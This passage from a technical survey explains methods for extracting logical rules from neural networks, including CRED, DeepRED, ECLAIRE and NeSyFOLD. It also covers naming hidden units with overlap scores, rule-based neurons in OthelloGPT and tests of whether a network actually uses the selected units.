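The code in these models is also spread across many signs. When Nalagatla and colleagues flipped those associated with a concept during a run, the scores of related tokens fell only after they had flipped roughly 200 to 500 signs.

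## Chaining trees across layers to recover known logical rules

CRED, a method from 2001 for networks with one hidden layer, uses a chain of trees to find what in the input turns the selected units on:

1. Fit a tree that predicts the network's answer from the hidden activations.
2. Treat each condition in that tree, such as "unit 2 is above 0.5", as a yes/no label, and fit a new tree that predicts this label from the inputs.
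3. In the rules from step 1, replace each condition with the rules from its own tree. The final rules mention only inputs.

González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, illustrate these steps with a small network that computes OR, which is true when at least one of its two inputs is 1. The network has three hidden units, h₀, h₁ and h₂:

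| x₀ | x₁ | h₀ | h₁ | h₂ | Score for "false" | Score for "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first tree splits on h₁ at 0 and then, where h₁ is on, splits on h₀ at 0. According to this tree, the network answers "true" if h₁ is off, or if h₁ and h₀ are both on. That simplifies to "h₁ is off or h₀ is on". Two more trees explain these conditions in terms of the inputs: h₀ is on when x₀ = 1, and h₁ is off when x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 1. Substituting both gives

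(x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 1) or x₀ = 1

which is the same as "x₀ = 1 or x₁ = 1".

None of the three hidden units computes OR. The first copies x₀, the second (h₁) is on for every input except 01, and the third is always off. h₁ matches OR on only two of the four inputs, which is no better than chance, yet the chain of trees recovers OR exactly. It would also recover OR if h₁ copied x₁. A correct final rule is therefore no evidence that any hidden unit represents the concept in the rule.

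### Why the rules multiply

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended CRED to networks with several hidden layers. It starts with a tree on the last hidden layer. Each condition in that tree becomes the label for a tree on the layer below, and so on down to the inputs. A final step merges all the intermediate rules into one set.

The merging can make the number of rules grow exponentially. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and the layer below has four alternative rules for each. Every combination of alternatives gives a separate rule, so one rule becomes 4³ = 64. If each alternative has two conditions, the 64 rules have six conditions each, and another layer of the same kind turns each of them into 4⁶ = 4,096 rules, or 262,144 in total. DeepRED deletes contradictory rules and redundant conditions as it merges, but 65 of its 141 test runs still failed, 54 of them because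 they ran out of memory. On a network that separated handwritten 1s from other digits, only four of 21 runs finished.

Some functions also have no short description in terms of the inputs. The parity of eight inputs is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Changing any single input changes the answer, so every rule must include all eight inputs, and a flat rule set needs 128 rules with eight conditions each. If rules can refer to intermediate results, parity takes seven pairwise XORs with two short rules each, or 14 rules in all. In *xDNN(ASP)*, Trieu and Son (2026) fit the same kind of chain but skip the substitution and keep each layer's rules in a logic program, where later rules can refer to earlier ones. They have tested it on two synthetic data sets. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) substitutes formulas layer by layer, but uses a logic whose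 truth values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so activations don't have to be converted to on/off states.

*REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) presents REM-D, a more efficient version of DeepRED. REM-D uses a newer tree algorithm, C5.0, and saves memory by substituting each layer's rules as soon as it has them. Its worst case is still exponential. The paper tests it on two breast-cancer tasks with about 1,000 gene measurements per patient. REM-D produced a median of 137 rules with 88.4% fidelity on the first task, and 103 rules with 92.6% fidelity on the second. In the first task, 91.3% of patients belonged to one class, so always predicting that class would have been more accurate than the extracted rules, which were 88.6% accurate.

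Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, removed the multiplication with ECLAIRE, a method that replaces a whole rule at once. For the rule with three conditions, ECLAIRE labels each input by whether all three hold, then fits one tree that predicts this label from the inputs. If that tree yields four alternatives, the rule becomes four rules instead of 64. ECLAIRE does this for every hidden layer separately, pools the resulting rules and classifies each input by a vote among the rules that match it. With C5.0 trees, the running time grows at most in proportion to dN³m, for d hidden layers, N inputs and at most m units per layer.

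The tradeoff is that ECLAIRE provides less information about individual units. Its rules describe when a combination of units has certain states, but not what turns each unit on or how one layer builds on another.

The table gives the average number of rules and the fidelity for four tasks. The last column gives the results for a C5.0 tree that predicts the network's answers from the inputs without using the hidden layers.

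| Task | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | Inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two inputs among ten | 9,150 rules, 88.1% | 3,337 rules, 88.2% | 87 rules, 91.4% | 1 rule, 53.0% |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 4,141 rules, 92.3% | 1,573 rules, 92.3% | 48 rules, 94.7% | 22 rules, 93.0% |
| Telescope signals (MAGIC) | 5,143 rules, 81.0% | 3,617 rules, 81.1% | 396 rules, 87.4% | 58 rules, 85.4% |
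| Letters of the alphabet | 16,203 rules, 4.1% | 13,144 rules, 4.0% | 1,219 rules, 55.7% | 468 rules, 60.3% |

Using the hidden layers makes a decisive difference only for XOR, where a greedy tree on the inputs finds no useful first split. On the breast-cancer and telescope data, ECLAIRE has about two points higher fidelity than the simple tree but needs two to seven times as many rules. On the letter data, ECLAIRE does worse than the simple tree, and DeepRED and REM-D perform close to random guessing among the 26 letters.

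Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bern2Edge*, obtained a much shorter rule set for the telescope data: 44 rules with an accuracy of 84.4%, against ECLAIRE's 396 rules and 84.6%. They did not extract these rules from the original network. They first trained a smaller network to imitate it, using adjustable curves called Bernstein polynomials as activation functions. The turning points of each curve help to divide a unit's range into intervals, and a condition requires the unit's weighted sum to fall within one of them:

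low ≤ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b ≤ high

The rules use only units in the first hidden layer, whose sums depend directly on the inputs, so a chain of trees is unnecessary. A small CART tree classifies the inputs that no rule covers.

Each condition in these rules can combine three of the ten telescope measurements, whereas ECLAIRE's conditions use one each, so the rules are not nine times as easy to read. But they have fewer conditions on average (1.86 against 3.82), so the total number of conditions is still far smaller. The comparison of fidelity is less reliable. Gamal El-Din and colleagues report 91.8% for their rules and 89.4% for ECLAIRE's, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported 87.4% for ECLAIRE on this data set and 89.4% on one of the breast-cancer tasks. The 91.8% also seems to measure agreement with the new network rather than with the original.

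### Twenty formulas with known answers

Nobody knows the correct rules for medical or telescope data, so González and colleagues trained networks on functions they had chosen themselves. Nineteen were random combinations of AND, OR and NOT, and one was the parity of eight inputs. The functions had between six and 14 inputs, and the training data contained every combination of input values. Each network had three hidden layers of tanh units. The first layer had twice as many units as inputs, and the last had two units. Training continued until the network was right on every combination, so the accuracy and fidelity of the extracted rules were equal.

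They then retrained the networks in two ways to simplify the rules. The first, connection pruning, sets one weight at a time to zero and trains the network further. If accuracy recovers to within one percentage point of its original level, the weight stays at zero. Otherwise the network returns to its previous weights. The procedure starts with weights whose neighbours are mostly intact, which spreads the cuts across the network.

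Polarisation pushes each unit's activations towards −1 and 1, the ends of tanh's range. For each unit, the method computes the average distance of its activations from zero over all inputs D:

ρ̂ = (1/|D|) Σᵢ |aᵢ|

and adds a penalty for falling short of a target ρ, which was 0.99:

penalty = ρ log(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂))

The penalty is zero if ρ̂ is 0.99, about 0.07 if it is 0.9 and about 0.64 if it is 0.5. The penalties for all hidden units are summed, multiplied by a weight β and added to the training objective. β starts at 0 and rises in steps of 0.1, and if accuracy falls, the procedure goes back to the last saved weights. Because the penalty uses absolute values, a unit that outputs 0.99 for every input has zero penalty. Polarisation therefore makes units two-valued at best, and some may end up with a single value that carries no information.

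González and colleagues extracted rules with DeepRED twice, once with any split thresholds and once with zero as the only threshold for hidden units. They compared every version with rules from the original networks under free thresholds:

| Network | Any threshold | Zero only |
|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | (baseline) | no significant difference |
| Pruned | no substantial change | clear fall in accuracy |
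| Polarised, then pruned | no substantial change | no significant difference |

The statistical tests could have missed small losses because there were at most 20 functions to compare, and some runs were unfinished for three of them. But the fall in the pruned networks is clear. The researchers explain that pruning concentrates the network's logic in fewer units, so each unit needs more than two states. Keeping the polarisation penalty during pruning prevented this, but then fewer connections could be removed. A threshold of zero probably worked in the unpruned networks because they had spare units. If one unit's useful threshold wasn't zero, a tree could choose another unit.

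A threshold at zero can fail, as it does for one unit of an XOR network in Trieu and Son. The unit's activations are −0.44 and −0.37 for the two inputs where XOR is false, and −0.23 and 0.52 for the two where it is true. A threshold of −0.3 reproduces XOR exactly, but a threshold of zero misclassifies the input with activation −0.23.

Pruning also helped when DeepRED was given only some of the input combinations. For 16 of the 20 functions, rules extracted from pruned networks using a quarter of the combinations were more accurate on the rest than an ordinary decision tree trained directly on the inputs. Rules from unpruned networks showed no significant advantage over the tree. The networks had been trained on every combination, so their hidden units could provide information about combinations that DeepRED was not given.

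### One function before and after retraining

With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", one of the target functions was

(x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅) ∨ (¬x₀ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄ ∧ ¬x₅)

The table shows the conditions on the first hidden layer that DeepRED used, and the inputs for which each one holds.

| Network | Condition | Holds when |
|---|---|---|
| Original | h₀ ≤ −0.26 | x₁ ∧ x₃ |
| Original | h₆ > 0.32 | ¬x₀ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄ ∧ ¬x₅ |
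| Original | h₇ ≤ −0.65 | (¬x₀ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₅) ∨ (¬x₀ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₅) |
| Original | h₈ > 0.12 | (x₄ ∧ x₅) ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ x₅) ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ x₅) |
| Retrained | h₀ ≤ −0.01 | x₁ ∧ x₃ |
| Retrained | h₅ > −0.01 | x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ |
| Retrained | h₈ > −0.01 | x₅ |
| Retrained | h₉ > −0.93 | ¬x₀ ∧ ¬x₄ |

In the original network, the answer is "true" if the condition on h₆ holds, or if the condition on h₀ holds together with at least one of those on h₇ and h₈. The condition on h₆ is the second half of the target function, but the first half is harder to see. When x₁ and x₃ are both 1, the condition on h₇ reduces to x₅ ∧ (¬x₀ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄), and the one on h₈ to x₅ ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₄). If x₅ is also 1, the condition on h₇ holds when x₂ is 1 and the one on h₈ holds when x₂ is 0, so at least one of them always holds. The rules are therefore exactly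 right, although no unit in them represents x₅.

In the retrained network, the answer is "true" if the conditions on h₀ and h₈ both hold, or if those on h₅ and h₉ hold and the one on h₈ does not. These rules are also exactly right, and they use seven conditions on the inputs instead of 35.

Even after polarisation, not every unit was a simple switch. DeepRED's rules for the second hidden layer of the retrained network use a single unit with two thresholds. They output "true" if its activation is at most −0.99 or above 0.88, and "false" otherwise. One threshold would not be enough because the two ends of the range represent the two halves of the target function.

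### The failure on parity

DeepRED's best and worst results both came on the parity problem. The best came from a network that Zilke and colleagues built by hand, with hidden layers of 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2 units. These sizes suit a design that computes XOR for pairs of inputs, then for pairs of the results, and so on, using two layers for each step. With that design, each tree has to learn only simple AND and OR functions, which avoids the trouble greedy trees have with XOR. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED recovered rules that matched the network on all of the other 106. An ordinary tree trained directly on the inputs did no better than guessing.

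According to González and colleagues, the intermediate rules also reproduced the hand-built features exactly. This is better evidence that a chain of trees can recover real hidden features than the results on their own 20 functions, because the designers of the hand-built network knew in advance what its hidden units should represent. The 20 functions have known answers only for the network as a whole.

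The method failed on networks that had learned parity through ordinary training. The networks were right on every input, but the extracted rules were at most 50% accurate on inputs the trees had not seen. Pruning and polarisation did not solve the problem, although accuracy was slightly higher for pruned networks. In earlier trials on networks with the same layout as the hand-built one, most of the logic lay between the inputs and the first hidden layer. The rules for that step used most of the inputs and overfitted the examples, and their accuracy on new inputs fell as the number of examples rose.

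Accuracy can fall below 0.5 because flipping any one of the eight bits changes the parity, so a tree that classifies a new input like its closest neighbours will be wrong. If a tree is trained on 255 of the 256 possible inputs and has only pure leaves, it always misclassifies the remaining one.

It is not clear how the trained networks computed parity. They may have counted, with one unit for "at least one input is 1", another for "at least two" and so on. Such a unit would be a true on/off unit, but it would depend on all eight inputs, and "at least four of eight" needs 70 separate rules in the form that DeepRED uses. An M-of-N rule, which says that at least M of N conditions hold, can express it in one line. But *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) searched for M-of-N rules in a variety of deep networks and, for the internal layers, often found none that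 were both simple and accurate enough.

### Whether retraining reveals concepts or creates them

Rules extracted from a retrained network may not describe the original, because retraining can change what the hidden units detect. In the example with six inputs, the condition on h₀ means x₁ ∧ x₃ both before and after retraining, but the condition on h₈ changed from a mixture of four rules to a copy of x₅. The unit h₆, which had detected the whole second half of the target function, no longer appears in the rules, and three other units now detect that half together. A researcher who saw only the retrained network would conclude that h₈ stands for x₅, which was false of the original.

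Both networks give the same answers, so we cannot tell from their outputs which hidden concepts are the "real" ones. For larger functions, pruning can also change the answers, because it was allowed to lower accuracy by up to one percentage point. With 14 inputs, that is up to 163 of the 16,384 possible input combinations.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues call methods of this kind "constrained" because they require changes to the network or its training. They also list consistency as one measure of a rule set's quality, meaning that rules extracted from different training runs make similar predictions. Predictions can agree even if the hidden units differ, so a test would have to compare the units themselves. One could retrain the same network several times and check whether h₈ becomes a copy of x₅ each time. Training it for equally long without pruning or the penalty would show how much its units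 change anyway. Comparing each unit's on/off states before and after retraining, for all 20 functions, would show whether h₀ or h₈ is the typical case. González and colleagues compare the size and accuracy of the rules, which cannot show this.

The objection matters mainly if people keep using the original network, because the retrained network's rules are then only a guess about how the original works. If the retrained network replaces the original, its rules describe the system in use, and the change is an improvement.

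The objection is stronger for *Bern2Edge*, which replaces the original network with a new one that has different activation functions. Gamal El-Din and colleagues also trained such a network on the telescope data without an original network to imitate, and obtained 46 rules with an accuracy of 84.2%, almost the same as before. Because the rules are about as short and accurate without the original network, they are weak evidence of what its hidden units represent.

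## Matching on/off units to named concepts

When the inputs already have names, as in "x₁ and x₃", a chain of trees can describe a unit exactly. In an image network, a unit depends on thousands of pixels, and a reader would learn very little from a rule about individual pixels. So researchers look for a word, such as "trees" or "crowd", that describes the inputs that turn the unit on.

The quickest way to match a unit to a concept is to look at the inputs that activate it most and see what they have in common. But if the top ten photographs all show dogs on grass, the unit might detect dogs, grass or daylight. Checking whether the unit is on or off for photographs of dogs indoors and of empty lawns can help to decide.

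Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, compare the on and off inputs directly. They trained a small ReLU network on MNIST, with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. For each unit, they average all the training images that turn it on, average all those that leave it off, and subtract the second average from the first. If s is the unit's state (0 or 1), p is the share of images with the unit on, and x is the brightness of one pixel, the resulting map shows

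average x when on − average x when off = cov(x, s) / (p(1 − p))

The map therefore shows which pixels vary with the unit, and these can include more than the unit detects. For example, a unit that detects a horizontal bar near the top would be on for most 5s and 7s, and its map would also show the other strokes of those digits. Comparing only the 7s that turn the unit on with the 7s that leave it off would remove much of this effect. Averaging also requires images that line up. MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, but a dog can be anywhere in a photograph, so averages of photographs are mostly blur.

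### Measuring overlap with labelled concepts

If the inputs have concept labels, we can measure how well a unit matches a concept with intersection over union (IoU), which is the "both" column in the table below divided by the "either" column. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate it with six photographs: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is on for the first three.

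| Candidate name | Concept present | Both | Either | IoU | On inputs with the concept | Concept inputs with the unit on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 67% | 100% |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 33% | 100% |
| pet | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| animal | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 100% | 50% |

IoU is perfect only for "pet". Recall, the share of on inputs that have the concept, is also perfect for "animal", which is too broad. Precision, the share of inputs with the concept that turn the unit on, is also perfect for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues use these terms because they treat the concept as a prediction of whether the unit is on. Asking people whether a unit's top images fit its label measures only recall, so it can't show that a name is too broad.

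### Scores that miss corrupted labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two sanity checks for 18 scoring methods. Both start with the correct concept for a unit and corrupt its labels. The missing labels test removes a random half of the labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds the same number of new labels to random inputs, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. The table shows how often scores fell by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1), averaged over eight sets of units from image and language models.

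| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

A method passed if its score fell for more than 90% of units in both tests, and also for idealised units that match their concept perfectly. Only five methods passed: correlation, IoU, F1, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall failed because extra labels can't reduce the share of inputs that have the concept among those that turn the unit on.

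Most of the other failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit is on for eight of 10,000 inputs, exactly those that contain its concept. If we wrongly label eight more inputs as containing the concept, accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9992, because the remaining 9,984 inputs still count as correct, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

Some evaluations of language models save effort by scoring a unit only on its strongest inputs and a random sample. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this method with 25 inputs of each kind. If a concept occurs in 0.2% of inputs, doubling its labels at random mislabels about another 0.2%. A random sample of 25 contains one of these mislabeled inputs only about 5% of the time, so the score usually stays the same even though half of the labels are wrong. Replacing the random extra labels with real broader categories gave nearly identical results, so the problem is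 not limited to artificial errors.

### Rules with named kernels

ERIC, the 2020 method by Townsend and colleagues, combines on/off kernels with a decision tree and labels written by hand. They trained VGG16, a convolutional network with 512 kernels in its last convolutional layer, on photographs of road scenes. They made ten tasks with three classes each from five kinds of scene. They then used a tree with up to five levels to predict the network's answer from the kernels' on/off states, and turned each path through the tree into a rule.

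On average, the rules were 9.5 percentage points less accurate on test images than the networks, but the gap ranged from 0.1 to 21.3 points. The most accurate rule set separated desert roads, forest roads and streets with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the network. It had 25 rules with 127 conditions in total and used 33 of the 512 kernels.

To name a kernel, Townsend and colleagues looked at the ten training images that activated it most. Some names were easy, such as "crowd", "cars" and "cliffs or mountains". Others were guesses. They called one kernel "grey" because some of its images had large grey areas. Another responded to forest scenes with something in the middle, such as a car, a lake or planks of wood, and they called it "TreesMisc". Written with these names, one rule classifies a picture with a crowd and no grass as a street. The rule is false in general but works when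 the only alternatives are desert and forest roads.

In *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) replaced the tree with an algorithm that learns rules with exceptions, like "it flies if it is a bird, unless it is a penguin". Their threshold for each kernel is 0.6 times its mean activation plus 0.7 times its standard deviation. They also tried a training method called Elite BackProp, which associates each class with a few strongly active kernels. The table gives accuracy, fidelity and the total number of conditions in the rules.

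| Task | Network's accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97% | 89%, 89%, 52 | 92%, 93%, 28 | 92%, 93%, 12 |
| 3 rooms | 94% | 81%, 82%, 118 | 84%, 85%, 49 | 86%, 87%, 16 |
| 5 rooms | 85% | 63%, 65%, 171 | 64%, 67%, 131 | 67%, 70%, 30 |
| 10 rooms | 70% | 36%, 39%, 208 | 42%, 46%, 131 | 44%, 49%, 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73%, 73%, 626 | 75%, 75%, 418 | 85%, 85%, 99 |

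NeSyFOLD's rules are clearly shorter than ERIC's, but its lead in accuracy is less certain because ERIC's code is proprietary and ERIC's figures come from earlier papers with separately trained networks. With five room classes, NeSyFOLD's rules disagree with the network on a third of the images, so even with perfect names for the units, the rules would describe a noticeably different classifier.

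Padalkar and colleagues automate the naming with segmentation masks, which assign every pixel of a photograph to an object such as "bed" or "wall". For each kernel, they take the ten images with the highest activations and find the region where the kernel is active. They score each object by its share of that region and add up the scores over the ten images. The kernel gets the name of the top object and of any others that score nearly as high, so a name can include more than one object, as in "cabinets door".

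They call this score IoU, but it leaves out the parts of the object where the kernel is inactive. It is really the recall score that failed the extra labels test, and it favours objects that fill much of the picture. Take an image of 1,000 pixels, with 500 of wall and 100 of bathtub, and a kernel that is active on 200 pixels:

| Object | Pixels in the image | Pixels in the active region | NeSyFOLD's score | True IoU |
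|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 500 | 110 | 110/200 = 0.55 | 110/590 = 0.19 |
| Bathtub | 100 | 80 | 80/200 = 0.40 | 80/220 = 0.36 |

The published score matches the kernel to "wall", although wall takes up barely more of the active region than it does of the whole picture. True IoU matches it to "bathtub". In Oikarinen and colleagues' comparison on neurons with known concepts, recall scored 0.672 and IoU scored 0.814.

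The check on the finished labels has the same bias. Padalkar and colleagues took correctly classified test images, found the kernels that were on in the matching rule, and looked for at least one of the named objects in each kernel's active region. Labels with more names did better, as one would expect. The check doesn't cover images where the object is present but the kernel is off, where an overly broad name would fail.

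### Successors from 2025

Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, blame the lost accuracy on making kernels binary after training, and make them binary during training instead. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, take the same approach with transformers. Their method, NeSyViT, replaces the output layer of a vision transformer with 128 sigmoid units. The training objective has three terms:

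- a contrastive term, which makes the activations similar for images of the same class and different for other classes;
- an entropy term, −z log z − (1 − z) log(1 − z) for each activation z, which is largest at 0.5 and so pushes activations towards 0 or 1;
- a sparsity term, which keeps most activations near 0.

After training, a unit counts as on if its value is above 0.5, and the same algorithm as in NeSyFOLD learns the rules. With ten room classes, the rules reached 94% accuracy using 14 conditions, compared with 76% for the standard transformer. With 43 traffic sign classes, they reached 98% using 51 conditions, compared with 99% for the transformer. Averaged over seven tasks, the rules were 5.14 percentage points more accurate than the transformer. This doesn't show that on/off units improve accuracy, because the training objective changed too. An ordinary classifier trained with the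 same three objective terms would be a fairer comparison.

The unit names are less convincing than the rules' accuracy. Three rules classify pictures of bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens with 99% accuracy. The first labels a picture a bedroom if the "bed" unit is on. When that unit is off, the second rule labels the picture a bathroom if the unit named "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range" is also off. Padalkar and Gupta admit that some names are misleading. The "bed" unit consistently responds to beds in bedroom images, but the other two units in these rules respond to mixtures of things.

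Even the "bed" unit may be misnamed. In six of the seven tasks, the average number of rules equals the number of classes, and the contrastive term rewards units for responding the same way to all images of a class. The unit could therefore be a bedroom detector named after the most common object in bedrooms. Testing it on pictures of an empty bedroom and of a bed in a shop would help to show whether it detects bedrooms or beds.

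Two other methods fit thresholds to existing networks. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) picks the most relevant units for each class, finds the best threshold for each unit and learns logical rules from the resulting on/off states. *VisionLogic* (2025) looks for small sets of features whose contributions through the output layer reproduce the network's prediction, and fits separate thresholds for each class. It then uses interventions to check the features' names, since a name based on correlation alone may point to the wrong part of the image.

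### Names that fail near the threshold

A name based on the strongest activations may not fit most of the inputs that turn a unit on. Suppose a unit is on for 1,000 photographs. The 100 with the highest activations all show dogs, but only 90 of the other 900 do. Anyone who looks at the top ten will call it a dog unit, yet only 19% of the photographs that turn it on contain a dog. A rule that tests whether the unit is on treats all 1,000 alike, so interpreting "on" as "dog" would usually be wrong.

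The risk is greatest when a low threshold turns the unit on for many inputs. ERIC's threshold is the kernel's mean, so a kernel can easily be on for a third or more of the training images, and ten images are a tiny and unusual sample of those. La Rosa and colleagues avoid part of this problem by naming each range of activations separately, but the names for the lowest ranges are mostly generic.

Names for the off state can fail in the same way. One of ERIC's rules identifies an image as a desert road if it has grass but no tree trunks, tree tops or "TreesMisc". The rule misclassified a forest road that had trees, and Townsend and colleagues suggest that there were too few to turn the kernels on. In the rule, "no tree tops" means only that the kernel's activation was at or below its mean. It would be better to choose names by sampling inputs from the whole on range, especially just above the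 threshold, and comparing them with inputs just below it.

### Concepts missing from the label set

An overlap score can only rank the available labels. If "pet" were missing from the list in the six-photograph example, the best remaining label would be "dog", with an IoU of 0.67. That would look like a good match, and no one could tell from the score that the right label was absent. Combining labels with "or" would solve this case, because "dog or cat" has an IoU of 1, but it would not help with a visual pattern that no combination of labels on the list describes.

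Townsend and colleagues expect that some kernels will need new words. "TreesMisc" is a placeholder name for one such kernel, which may respond to a regularity that people don't immediately see. A unit that scores low for every label may therefore respond to several unrelated things, or to one thing that nobody has labelled.

### From board positions to neurons in OthelloGPT

Board games avoid much of this problem because we can label every square in every position. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied OthelloGPT, a 25-million-parameter transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. A move is legal if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. OthelloGPT learned from sequences of random legal moves, without being given the rules, and over 99% of its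 predictions are legal.

Linear probes also provide evidence that the states of the squares are the right concepts to match units to. After layer 5, probes can predict from the model's activations whether a square is empty or which player's disc it holds, with 99.4% accuracy. When Singh and colleagues erased the directions that the probes used and trained new probes, accuracy fell to 33%, the level expected from guessing.

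They then ran the decision tree in the opposite direction. Instead of predicting a class from activations, each tree predicts one neuron's activation from 320 yes/no facts about the game:

- 192 record whether each of the 64 squares is empty, mine or yours;
- 64 record which square the last move was on;
- 64 record which discs the last move flipped.

The trees had four levels and were trained on 6,000 games. To turn a tree into a rule, Singh and colleagues split its leaves into a high and a low group at the threshold that minimizes the variance within the groups. Each path to a high leaf is a list of conditions joined by "and", and the neuron's description joins these lists with "or". One list might be "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", which makes C0 a legal move along a diagonal. Because the tree is fitted to weak activations as well as strong ones, the description doesn't depend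 on a few top examples.

A neuron counted as well described if the tree explained more than 70% of the variance in its activation (R² > 0.7). In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) met this criterion. The trees fitted better than sparse linear regression or RIPPER, an older rule-learning algorithm.

The other 1,135 neurons may still follow rules. A tree with four levels can check at most four facts on any path. That covers a line with an empty square, two opposing discs and one of the player's own, but a line with three opposing discs needs five. Singh and colleagues mention this limit and suggest that some neurons respond to continuous quantities or work only in groups. They also cite research on mechanisms that track which discs change owner from move to move and don't follow simple rules. Their experiments don't show how many neurons are of each kind. The R² cutoff is also somewhat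 arbitrary, since a neuron at 0.69 hardly differs from one at 0.71.

To test the descriptions, Singh and colleagues replaced the activations of the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. The model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activations, its performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. This is good evidence that the trees capture what matters about these neurons. But it doesn't show that on/off states are enough, because a tree with 16 leaves can output up to 16 different activations.

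A more specific test covered each of the 60 playable squares. For each square, the researchers chose two patterns that make it a legal move, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They set the neurons whose rules matched one pattern to zero and measured the effect in positions where only that pattern made the move legal. As a control, they measured the effect in positions where only the other pattern made it legal. They averaged the results over squares.

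| Effect on the move's probability | All 60 squares | Control | 48 outer squares | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall, in percentage points | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly matter more for the pattern in their rules than for the control pattern. Singh and colleagues put the difference at about five to ten times, but that figure fits only the stricter measures on the outer squares, which they examined separately after finding weaker results near the centre. The average fall in probability is about twice as large as in the controls. Even on the outer squares, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases, so other parts of the model must also help to predict it.

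The model's accuracy on legal moves stayed above 99%, but this measure is insensitive. In one position, the intervention reduced the raw score of a legal move from 8.6 to 4.0, but the prediction still counted as correct because illegal moves scored around 2.2.

A correct description of when a neuron is on may not explain what it does. Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons that best matched the condition "the disc on G2 was just flipped". The output weights of two of them add the information that G2 now belongs to the opponent. The other two do something else related to G2.

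## Testing whether the network uses the selected units

A unit can predict the class perfectly and still play no part in the network's decision. Take an invented network with three units, U, V and W, in its last hidden layer. Its margin, the score for class 2 minus the score for class 1, is

margin = 0·u + v + w − 1.5

and the network answers "class 2" when the margin is positive.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
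|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| U | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| V | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| W | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither V nor W alone separates the classes, so a tree splits on U at 1.0 and stops. Its accuracy and fidelity are both 100%. But U's outgoing weight is zero, so changing U cannot affect the margin. Setting V to 0 makes the network predict class 1 for all six inputs, although V does not appear in the tree.

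An outgoing weight of exactly zero is unlikely without pruning, because the network would normally learn to use such an informative unit. But a small weight has nearly the same effect if other units contribute much more to the margin.

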